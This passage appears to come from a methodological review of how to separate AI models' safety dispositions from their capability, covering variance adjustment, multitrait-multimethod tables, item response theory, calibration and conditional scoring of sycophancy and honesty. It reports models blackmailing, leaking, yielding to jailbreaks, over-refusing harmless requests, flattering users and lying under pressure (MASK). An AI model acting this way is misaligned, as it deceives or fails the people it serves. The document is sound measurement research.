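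The researchers adjusted the safety ranks for capability across the seven developers with at least three models each, 33 models in all. Developers then accounted for 51% of the variance in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 67% of the variance in resisting jailbreaks. Dividing 33 models into seven groups at random would account for about 19%. After a correction for the number of groups, the effect sizes were 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. No single company produced the result, since leaving out any one developer gave values from 0.27 to 0.39 for the first and from 0.41 to 0.69 for the second.

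This is some of the better evidence that behavioural scores contain more than measured capability and noise. Random error in the capability score is also unlikely to explain the jailbreak result. Capability correlated with resisting jailbreaks at 0.34 in this panel. Even if the capability score's reliability were only 0.7, true capability would account for about 17% of the variance in jailbreak resistance, and controlling for the score already removes most of that.

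However, the adjustment covers only what MMLU and GPQA measure, which is mostly knowledge and reasoning on fixed questions. Developers may differ in skills that these tests miss. For example, Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's by their skill at multi-step tasks. A model that is poor at following a long scenario might miss an opportunity for blackmail and so look well behaved. Wang and colleagues piloted a tool-use benchmark, but it measured multi-step skill poorly because it rewarded models for exact command syntax. A developer could also have trained heavily on material that resembles MMLU and GPQA, which would make its models look more capable than they are. The adjustment would then compare them with models that are more capable.

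The calculation also assumes that capability has the same relation to safety at every company. Among five Anthropic models, capability correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks at +0.71, while among four Mistral models the correlation was −1.00. A single line for all companies would fit neither group, and the mismatch would end up in the residuals. The difference between the companies may be chance, but there are too few models to rule out a real one. The comparison also does not identify a cause, because companies differ in their data, training methods and goals all at once. It therefore does not show that anyone chose these safety scores or could change them without affecting capability.

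### The choice of capability axis

Adjusting for capability requires choosing how to measure it, and reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this thoroughly, though its subject was how well one language model can convey a concept to another in words. Its 1,270 concepts were criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke has a proper setup and punchline.

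The researchers scored 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, on how well each model's use of a concept agreed with the other models'. They plotted these scores against a capability index based on 240 simple judgements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a certain feature. For each concept, they fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve and kept whichever fitted the data better. They called a concept "rising" if scores were still climbing among the strongest models. If scores had levelled off, they called it "bounded" when the ceiling was clearly below what the strongest models achieved on simple rules, and "reaches" otherwise.

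The researchers then repeated the whole analysis with other capability axes.

| Capability axis | Rank correlation with original index | Rising | Reaches | Bounded | Concepts that changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 1.00 | 884 | 321 | 65 | |
| First component of the index's five sub-scores | 0.97 | 859 | 373 | 12 | 30% |
| First component of the concept scores | 0.94 | 1,012 | 198 | 47 | 27% |
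| Models' ranks, equally spaced | 1.00 | 269 | 728 | 273 | 56% |

The last axis, the first component of the sub-scores, puts the models in exactly the same order as the original index, yet more than half of the concepts changed group because the spacing between models differs. The four strongest models span 0.42 units on the original index but only 0.13 on the first component. Scores that look as if they have reached a limit when they stay flat over the longer span could belong to a curve that is still rising when the span is this short.

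The choice of capability measure also affects one of the paper's main findings, that bounded concepts were disproportionately about identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona. This held with the original index and with equally spaced ranks, but not with either component of the index. Random error in the original index had much less effect. When the researchers varied each model's capability within its margin of error, the bounded group ranged from 46 to 100 concepts, and only 3% of concepts most often fell into a different group from their original one. The margin of error for one index therefore greatly understates how much the conclusions could change with another.

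The original index also agreed imperfectly with an outside leaderboard. For the six models on both lists, it correlated with the leaderboard's average at 0.64 to 0.67. If the two were equally good measures of the same capability, each would have a reliability of about 0.65, close to the 0.7 in the worked example. Most of the disagreement came from Gemma-2-27B, which Spangher and colleagues had rated below the smaller Gemma-2-9B because it answered questions with several clauses no better than chance. Without it, the correlation rose to 0.87. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but Gemma-2-27B's poor performance on one question format evidently distorted its place on the index.

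The component of the concept scores is also circular, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures capability with the same scores that capability is supposed to explain. A behavioural study makes the same mistake if its capability index includes a test of the behaviour. For example, Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks include TruthfulQA. Adjusting TruthfulQA scores for an index built from all eight would remove part of any disposition to honesty that the test measures.

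Wang and colleagues used ranks, which still require an assumption about spacing, namely that each step from one model to the next is equally large. Researchers who claim that a behaviour is distinct from capability should therefore repeat the adjustment with several capability indices, made from different benchmarks and on different scales. They should also publish the unadjusted correlations, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the adjustment.

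### Adjusting for too much

Controlling for capability, even with a perfect index, can remove part of a disposition's effect on behaviour if the disposition acts partly through capability. Studies of obesity and death have a similar problem. Obesity causes diabetes, which causes some of the deaths, so a study that compares only people with the same diabetes status leaves out the deaths that obesity causes through diabetes. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* describes this example and reports that a review judged 34 of 97 studies possibly over-adjusted in this way.

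Suppose that training makes a language model more careful. Careful models make fewer mistakes on benchmarks, so each unit of carefulness raises measured capability by 0.6 units. Each unit of capability raises truthfulness by 0.5 units, so carefulness raises truthfulness by 0.3 through capability. If carefulness also raises truthfulness directly by 0.2, its total effect is 0.5. Adjusting for capability leaves only the direct effect of 0.2, which understates the total effect of carefulness.

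Adjustment can also change the sign of an effect. If careful models also write longer answers, with more claims that might be wrong, the direct effect could be −0.1. Carefulness would still make models more truthful overall, by 0.2, but the adjusted figure would suggest the opposite. *Not always towards the null* concludes that adjusting for an intermediate step like this can shrink an effect, exaggerate it or reverse it.

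Whether to adjust therefore depends on the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that estimating the effects of two variables may require separate analyses, because one must be held constant when estimating the other's effect but not the reverse. Researchers should adjust for capability if they already have models' capability scores and want to know whether an honesty test adds information. If they want to know how much honesty training reduces false statements, they should not adjust for capability measured after the training, because the training may have worked partly by improving capability.

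*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared safety with scores on a multilingual version of MMLU for ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU scores correlated negatively with the rate of successful attacks (−0.47) and positively with cultural sensitivity (+0.84). Subtracting each model's average and each language's average reduced these correlations to −0.03 and +0.23. This is evidence that a model is not much safer in the languages it handles unusually well. But subtracting each model's average also removes every difference between models that holds across languages, including any difference in disposition, so the adjusted figures cannot settle whether more capable models are safer.

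Capability can also multiply the effect of a disposition, in which case subtracting the harm predicted from capability gives the wrong answer. Suppose two weak models attempt 80% and 20% of harmful requests and succeed in 5% of their attempts, while two strong models have the same attempt rates but always succeed. The weak models do harm in 4% and 1% of cases, and the strong ones in 80% and 20%. Predicting harm from capability gives 2.5% for the weak models and 50% for the strong ones, so the residuals are ±1.5 points for the weak pair and ±30 for the strong pair. The weak and strong models that attempt 80% of requests have the same disposition, but the weak model's residual is a twentieth of the size. Dividing each model's harm rate by its success rate would recover its attempt rate, but this requires measuring success separately.

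## Do different tests of the same disposition agree?

Statistical adjustment can show that models differ in something besides measured capability, but it can't identify what. If the difference is in a disposition such as caution, different tests of caution should rank the models similarly, even if one test is multiple choice and another asks for written answers. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the multitrait-multimethod design to check this. Researchers using it put the correlations between all the tests in one table.

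The correlations below are invented. The traits are steadfastness and refusal of harmful requests. One method uses multiple-choice questions, and the other uses a second language model to judge written answers.

| | Steadfastness, choice | Refusal, choice | Steadfastness, written | Refusal, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfastness, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, choice | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
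| Steadfastness, written | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Refusal, written | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The diagonal contains each test's reliability because, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* points out, a test's correlation with itself would always be 1. These should be the highest values in the table. The other cells matter as follows:

- Tests of the same trait by different methods correlate at 0.60 and 0.55. These values must be well above zero, or the tests lack convergent validity.
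- They must also be higher than 0.15 and 0.20, the correlations when both trait and method differ.
- They should be higher than 0.35 and 0.40, the correlations when the traits differ but the method is the same. Otherwise, how researchers test a model matters more than what they test it for.

In this example, different traits correlate about 0.2 more strongly when the method is the same. That difference is a method effect.

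The table can also test the sceptic's hypothesis that capability alone links the four tests. If it does, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on capability. Multiplying the two same-trait correlations then gives the product of all four loadings, and so does multiplying the two same-method correlations, or the two between tests that share neither trait nor method. The three results must therefore be equal, apart from sampling error. They are 0.33, 0.14 and 0.03, so a single factor cannot explain the table.

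### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted this method to 56 existing benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, because nobody had designed the set to measure every trait with every method. They assigned 17 benchmarks to four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 to seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

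The study dropped eight benchmarks before comparing the rest. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, a model's rank depended partly on whether it followed the answer format. For example, the instructions for bAbI asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

The researchers computed the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks for the same capability concept than between benchmarks for the same safety concept. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones. Correlations between two refusal tests, two bias tests or two tests of safety detection were often near zero or negative. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because two tests of exactly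 the same disposition should still correlate at about 0.7 even if each has a reliability of only 0.7.

The capability tests had the opposite problem, with convergent validity but no discriminant validity. With summarisation excluded, benchmarks for the same capability correlated with each other, but no more strongly than benchmarks for different capabilities.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability, which may affect many scores. General ability can hide agreement between safety tests as well as create it. Suppose two tests of the same disposition correlate at only 0.10, but one correlates with capability at +0.5 and the other at −0.5. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.10 + 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, so the tests agree fairly well among equally capable models. The researchers suggest subtracting the first principal component of all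 the benchmarks, but that component would include the safety tests themselves. A capability index built without safety tests would avoid this circularity.

### One shared trait or two separate traits

Total scores conceal which questions each model got right. Desai and colleagues therefore also analysed individual answers for the 37 benchmarks that score each answer as simply right or wrong. They used the simplest form of item response theory, in which the chance of success on a question follows the same logistic curve as in the example of the easy and hard tests, with a model's trait θ in place of its capability. For each pair of benchmarks, the analysis had three steps:

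1. Take equal numbers of questions from both benchmarks and hide 20% of the answers.
2. Fit the formula to the other answers twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark.
3. Predict the hidden answers with both versions and compare their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

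If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate traits should improve the predictions very little.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
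| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small partly because both versions estimate how hard each question is, and those estimates account for much of the predictive accuracy. The order of the rows is more informative than the size of the gains. Separate traits help no more for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. A single trait can fit an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it fits two capability benchmarks, which is consistent with the high correlation that Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS. On average, a single trait fits two benchmarks of the same safety concept less well, although over-refusal is an exception.

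### Refusal and over-refusal

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model scores well on refusal benchmarks by declining harmful requests and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless ones. The average rank correlation between the two kinds of benchmark was −0.42, and no other combination of concepts benefited as much from being treated as separate traits.

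A single disposition is enough to produce this result, even though it looks like evidence for two. Suppose each model refuses when a request seems dangerous enough, and models differ only in their threshold *t*. The chance of refusing a request with apparent danger *h* is 1/(1 + e^(t − h)). Harmful requests have an apparent danger of 1, and harmless requests that sound alarming have an apparent danger of −1.

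| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

In this form of item response theory, the estimate of a model's trait depends only on how many questions the model gets right in total. With equal numbers of questions from both tests, the most and least cautious models have the same total, so the shared-trait version gives them the same estimate and predicts their answers badly. Separate traits predict the answers much better, even though a single number, the threshold, generated all the scores. If we reverse the scoring of the over-refusal test, so that refusing counts as a success on both tests, a single trait fits these data exactly.

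Desai and colleagues note that their shared-trait version cannot represent an inverse relationship, so they reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before comparing them with capability. They do not report doing the same for refusal and over-refusal, so the gain of 0.062 does not show that these are two dispositions. Repeating the analysis with one of these two tests reversed would be a fair check.

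A common threshold alone would produce a rank correlation close to −1, not −0.42, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Models may also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This skill raises both scores, which makes the correlation less negative, and it may well be part of general capability. The refusal and over-refusal scores could then both depend on a disposition, the threshold, as well as on this skill.

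There is better evidence that over-refusal is distinct from capability. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench correlated more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, by 0.52 to 0.62 on average, ignoring sign. If capability were the only factor, over-refusal tests could agree strongly only if they loaded heavily on it, and they would then correlate strongly with capability tests too. All the over-refusal tests use written answers and a language model as judge, which could make them agree. But several refusal tests use the same format and judge, and refusal correlates negatively with over-refusal, so a method effect that simply raises every correlation cannot explain both results.

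### Agreement from a shared format

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender, so they come close to Campbell and Fiske's design, with race and gender as the traits and the benchmarks as the methods. Desai and colleagues found that scores for different groups from one benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the same-group average was at most 0.28. If the scores measured what they are named for, the same-group correlations should have been the higher ones. This is strong evidence of a method effect, and it means that a gender-bias score from one benchmark is little help in predicting how a model will rank on another.

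The researchers also took pairs of benchmarks from the reasoning, comprehension and refusal sets, and predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format (multiple choice, written answers matched to a key, or written answers judged by a language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between a language-model judge and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. Replacing the default judge on four benchmarks with another model barely changed the result.

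These coefficients are weaker evidence than the bias scores because concept and format overlap heavily. In this group, all the benchmarks that use a language-model judge measure refusal, and only one refusal benchmark doesn't use one. That benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SGBench, agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with other refusal tests. Much of the evidence that format outweighs concept among refusal tests depends on it. The rest comes mainly from reasoning and comprehension tests, which agree with each other although their names differ. A convincing comparison would need reasoning tests with a language-model judge and more refusal tests without one.

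The SGBench result also shows that a test's format can change what it measures. Picking the safer of two options tests knowledge, whereas refusing a harmful request tests conduct. Scores on the multiple-choice part correlated at about 0.5 with scores on two reasoning benchmarks, as we would expect if picking the safer option mostly takes careful reading. But when the multiple-choice part was paired with each of those benchmarks, the analysis of individual answers favoured separate traits, so the evidence is mixed.

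### Tests with the wrong name

A test can also disagree with others of its kind because it measures something else. Desai and colleagues checked for this by comparing how strongly a benchmark correlated, on average and ignoring sign, with the others in its group and with those in another group. The average correlation for BBQ accuracy was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

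The fairness test from DecodingTrust, a collection of trustworthiness tests, aligned more closely with knowledge benchmarks, by 0.14. In this test, the model predicts whether people earn over $50,000 a year from attributes such as race, gender, age and education, and its answers are compared across groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may give more unequal answers and so score worse.

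However, the comparison also depends on how strongly the tests within each group correlate. Bias benchmarks barely correlate with each other, so a bias test that depends even moderately on capability could appear to belong with the reasoning tests. The result shows that BBQ accuracy is a poor guide to other bias scores, though it may still contain some information about bias. That limitation matters in practice because BBQ was the only bias benchmark from the study's set in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

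Mislabelling can also make a disposition look like a lack of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The scoring rules counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the model's score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers try to measure dispositions by giving language models questionnaires designed for people, most often ones that cover the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two such questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items. Each model answered them under 1,250 different prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. A biography might tell the model that it works in an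 animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli.

For each model, the researchers then correlated scores on the two questionnaires across the 1,250 variations. The table shows the average correlation for the same trait and how far it exceeded the correlations for different traits. They wanted this gap to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap over different traits |
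|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Reliability, meaning how well the test items for one trait agree, followed a similar pattern. On a common measure, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B and averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B. It generally rose with size among models trained to follow instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues observe that these improvements accompany better performance on reading and reasoning benchmarks, and suspect that the same mechanisms explain both.

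A model therefore needs some capability before its answers form a consistent profile, which makes models harder to compare. A model that answers at random will average near the middle of the scale on every trait. If more capable models consistently describe a pleasant assistant, they will score higher on agreeableness. Agreeableness will then correlate with capability even if the models differ only in their ability to answer the questionnaire consistently.

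The high correlations in the table show that when a biography leads a model to answer one questionnaire in a more extraverted way, the same model also answers the other in a more extraverted way. They do not show that models differ from one another in personality. Both tests are questionnaires, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms they are close to a single method. Comparing a questionnaire with a test of behaviour would be more demanding. The study's behavioural evidence comes from social media posts, which changed when the researchers instructed models to express particular traits.

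### Answers and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared twelve models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. They used a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test of social bias, and factual questions on which models rated their confidence before and after a review. To test sycophancy, they gave each model moral dilemmas, then presented them again with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

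The expected links between traits and tasks came from research on people, in whom agreeableness, for example, goes with conformity. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance, so the models' answers may have some relation to their behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the expected direction, which is about what chance would give, so the trait names barely helped predict which behaviour would go with them. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

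This analysis fitted each language model separately, using repeated runs with different system prompts and amounts of randomness. It mainly tests whether a model behaves more sycophantically in conditions where it describes itself as more agreeable. The study also found that training models to follow instructions makes most of their self-descriptions more stable, which leaves little variation to relate to behaviour. Self-descriptions could be weakly linked to behaviour within one model and still be strongly linked to it when different models are compared.

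Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tried to predict from the models' scores whether a model had been given the persona. In one version, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 52, with other traits held constant, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Across three wordings of the persona, its effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent.

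Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, seem to contradict this. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every character on a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire, then played the character while responding to 4,950 statements of opinion that invited agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything regardless of the persona. (The abstract gives the largest standardised difference between high- and low-agreeableness personas as 2.33, but the largest in the detailed results is 1.28.)

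The two findings can both be true. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default assistant, whereas Shah and colleagues compared agreeable personas with disagreeable ones. The default assistant may already be quite agreeable. In Shah and colleagues' study, most models were more sycophantic without a persona than with one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed at a rate of 0.36 by default and 0.05 on average across the personas. The studies also counted different behaviours as sycophancy, with Han and colleagues measuring changes to an earlier answer and Shah and colleagues measuring expressed agreement.

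The persona study varies the characters within each model, so it shows that describing an agreeable character can make a model agree more, but not that models with more agreeable default profiles are more sycophantic. Comparing the published averages between models could mislead. Across the 13 models, the average agreeableness rating correlates with the average rate of sycophancy at about 0.69, but the correlation falls to about −0.12 without Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B. Those three models gave nearly the same rating to very different characters, so their high average ratings probably reflect poor use of the questionnaire.

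### Bad tests or broad concepts?

Weak agreement between tests of the same named disposition could mean that some of the tests are bad. For example, unreachable answers in bAbI and refusals on WMDP make scores reflect something other than the intended property. It could also mean that each test works but the name covers several behaviours. The DecodingTrust bias test gives higher scores for equal predictions across groups, while another bias benchmark gives higher scores for treating groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without any error in either test.

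Sycophancy may be a broad concept of this kind. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the second study, these factors correlated at 0.27 to 0.62, which suggests that they are distinct but share a common theme. Experiments that steer models internally also suggest that sycophancy has several parts.

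However, the ratings show how people perceive conversations, not how the behaviours vary between models. The researchers in that study also instructed some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user. Those instructions change agreement and flattery together, which raises the correlation between them. Models without such instructions might flatter users while still correcting their mistakes.

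Desai and colleagues point out that parts of a useful measure need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, to indicate whether a baby needs help. A safety score could likewise combine unrelated failures. It could usefully summarise risk, but it would not measure a single disposition, and a low score on one part would not predict a low score on another.

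If the tests are bad, a behavioural profile may contain fewer real dimensions than it has names, but if the concepts are broad, it may contain more. To tell which is true, researchers could test two narrow behaviours, such as dropping a correct answer under pressure and praising poor work, in several formats each. If tests of each behaviour agree across formats but the two behaviours are not correlated across models, sycophancy is too broad a name. If even the narrow tests disagree, either the tests are faulty or the behaviour depends so much on the situation that models have no general disposition to measure.

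## Can a test be scored so that competence drops out?

Tests of the same disposition can disagree because competence affects each of them differently. Researchers can adjust for competence afterwards or design the scoring so that competence doesn't affect it. They face three problems. A model may appear harmless because it lacks the skill to perform the act being tested. It may misunderstand the question, so its answer reveals little about its tendencies. Or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with real users.

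AgentHarm counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, so a lack of skill can raise an agent's safety score. As Wang and colleagues explain, the score is one minus the average share of grading criteria that the agent meets across harmful tasks. An agent that attempts every task but meets only a fifth of the criteria scores 0.80, as does one that refuses four tasks in five and completes the rest. The benchmark's software records refusals separately but does not use them in the score. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the safety score would help distinguish unwilling models from incompetent ones.

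### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true (1 or 0). Lower is better. For a model's confidence *c* in the answer it chooses, the score splits into two terms:

Brier score = average of (P(c) − c)² + average of P(c)(1 − P(c))

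Here P(c) is the share of the model's answers with confidence *c* that are correct. The first term is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS (root mean square) calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect accuracy. The table shows three invented models, each of which has the same confidence in all its answers.

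| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Q | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| R | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Model P is perfectly calibrated and model R is overconfident, yet R has a much better Brier score because it knows more.

This explains why the two measures of calibration in *Safetywashing* gave such different results. Across the chat models Ren and colleagues tested on MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The figures for base models were 98.6% and 2.5%, and image-recognition models showed the same contrast. With 26 chat models, a correlation of 20% is compatible with true values from about −21% to 55%, so calibration may still be related to accuracy, but clearly much less strongly than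 the Brier score is.

Dropping the refinement term does not guarantee that competence drops out of the score. If every model were completely certain of every answer, the RMS calibration error would equal one minus accuracy, so it would have a perfect negative correlation with accuracy. The measure separates calibration from competence only because real models differ in how confident they are. It also ignores whether a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Models P and Q have no calibration error, even though each is equally confident in all its answers.

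Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy may change little. They still prefer measures with a built-in control for capability, because once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers tend to ignore advice about how to use it.

### Scoring only what the model knows

Conditional scoring applies the same idea to sycophancy. Suppose model A can correctly answer 90 of 100 questions and model B can correctly answer 50. When a user suggests a wrong answer, each model accepts it on 10% of the questions it can answer correctly and 80% of those it can't.

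| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yields on questions it knows | 9 of 90 | 5 of 50 |
| Yields on questions it does not know | 8 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Raw sycophancy rate | 17% | 45% |
| Rate on known questions only | 10% | 10% |

B's raw sycophancy rate is far higher, but the conditional rate is the same for both models, so the whole difference in raw rates comes from competence.

However, the conditional rate scores each model on different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Suppose models A and B know the answers to the same 50 easy questions, and A also knows the answers to 40 harder ones. If each would yield on 4% of the easy questions and 17.5% of the harder ones, A's conditional rate is 10% and B's is 4%. The more capable model looks more sycophantic, although the two yield at the same rate on the questions they both know.

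Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. In the original example, suppose each question has four options and the models guess when they do not know the answer. On average, A answers 92.5 questions correctly and B answers 62.5. If they abandon lucky guesses as readily as other answers they are unsure of, the conditional rates become 12% and 24%, which again partly reflect the difference in knowledge.

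Researchers can reduce the first error by comparing models only on questions that all of them answer correctly, but with many models this leaves mostly easy questions. They can also estimate each question's difficulty with item response theory. Asking each question several times, in different wordings, reduces the effect of guessing.

### Sycophancy in six languages

Pokharel and Agrawal (October 2026) show how conditional scoring works in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They gave three models 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and MMLU, translated into six languages. After each answer, they applied four kinds of pressure, such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?", without ever naming an alternative answer. They recorded whether the first answer was correct and whether the model then changed it. The table averages the results over languages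 and kinds of pressure.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Changed any answer | Changed a correct answer | Changed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 48% | 65% | 49% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 50% | 74% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 64% | 50% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 65% | 52% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 77% | 31% | 21% | 64% |
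| GPT-5.4 mini, MMLU | 80% | 33% | 23% | 69% |

All three models changed wrong answers much more often than correct ones, as in the invented example. When they changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct about 40% to 45% of the time, so a raw sycophancy rate also penalises models for fixing their mistakes.

Conditional scoring did not remove the differences between models, though. On MMLU, the gap between Llama and GPT was 42 points when all answers were counted and 40 points when only correct ones were. The most accurate model remained the least sycophantic on average. But when the user said flatly that the answer was incorrect and asked the model to reconsider, GPT abandoned a larger share of its correct answers than Qwen did on both tests (39% against 31%, and 48% against 42%). Three models are too few to show how the conditional rate relates to capability, but their ranking evidently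 depends on the kind of pressure the user applies.

Within each model, by contrast, the languages in which it answered more questions correctly tended to be those in which it abandoned more correct answers. Rank correlations across the six languages ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 in the six combinations of model and test, but a more detailed statistical analysis found clear evidence of the relation in only one combination. Differences in difficulty could produce this pattern, because a model's stronger languages would include more questions that it only just answers correctly.

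Differences in which questions Qwen answered correctly can hardly explain the largest gap. On TruthfulQA, Qwen answered 70 questions correctly in English and abandoned 64% of those answers. In Japanese it answered 60 correctly and abandoned 10%. If those 60 questions were all among the 70, Qwen would still have abandoned 58% of its English answers to them, even if it had abandoned its answers to all ten of the others.

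This does not prove that Qwen is more deferential in English. The model may have understood the objections less well in Japanese, or the translated objections may have been milder. Conditional scoring checks whether a model can answer the question, but not whether it understands the objection.

A model may also give a correct first answer without knowing it securely. Telling the models to reason briefly in English before answering reduced the rate of abandoned correct answers by 16 to 34 points. For every model and test, this worked better than telling them not to change an answer just because someone disagreed. One explanation is that the models gave up some correct answers because they had not worked them out properly, rather than because they tend to agree with the user.

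### Separating lies from mistakes

MASK applies conditional scoring to honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and includes a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Ren and colleagues score an example in three steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. Separately, it answers a neutral question about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions.
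2. A second language model works out what each response asserts. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the example counts as "no belief".
3. A program compares the results. The model lied if its response under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and it is accurate if its neutral answer matches the truth.

A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is scored as inaccurate but honest. Asking the model repeatedly makes it less likely that a lucky guess will count as a belief. In one of the six kinds of example, the prompt supplies the facts, so every model has the same information. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic scoring on 86.4%.

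The correlation of −0.60 between honesty and training compute depends partly on how the score treats unclear cases. Lies count as a share of *all* examples, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both improve a model's score. The table gives some of the published results, and its last column shows lies as a share of only the examples that were clearly either honest or lies.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies among clear cases |
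|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 14% | 13% | 73% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 22% | 28% | 50% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 48% | 27% | 26% | 36% |
| Grok 2 | 73% | 14% | 63% | 23% | 82% |

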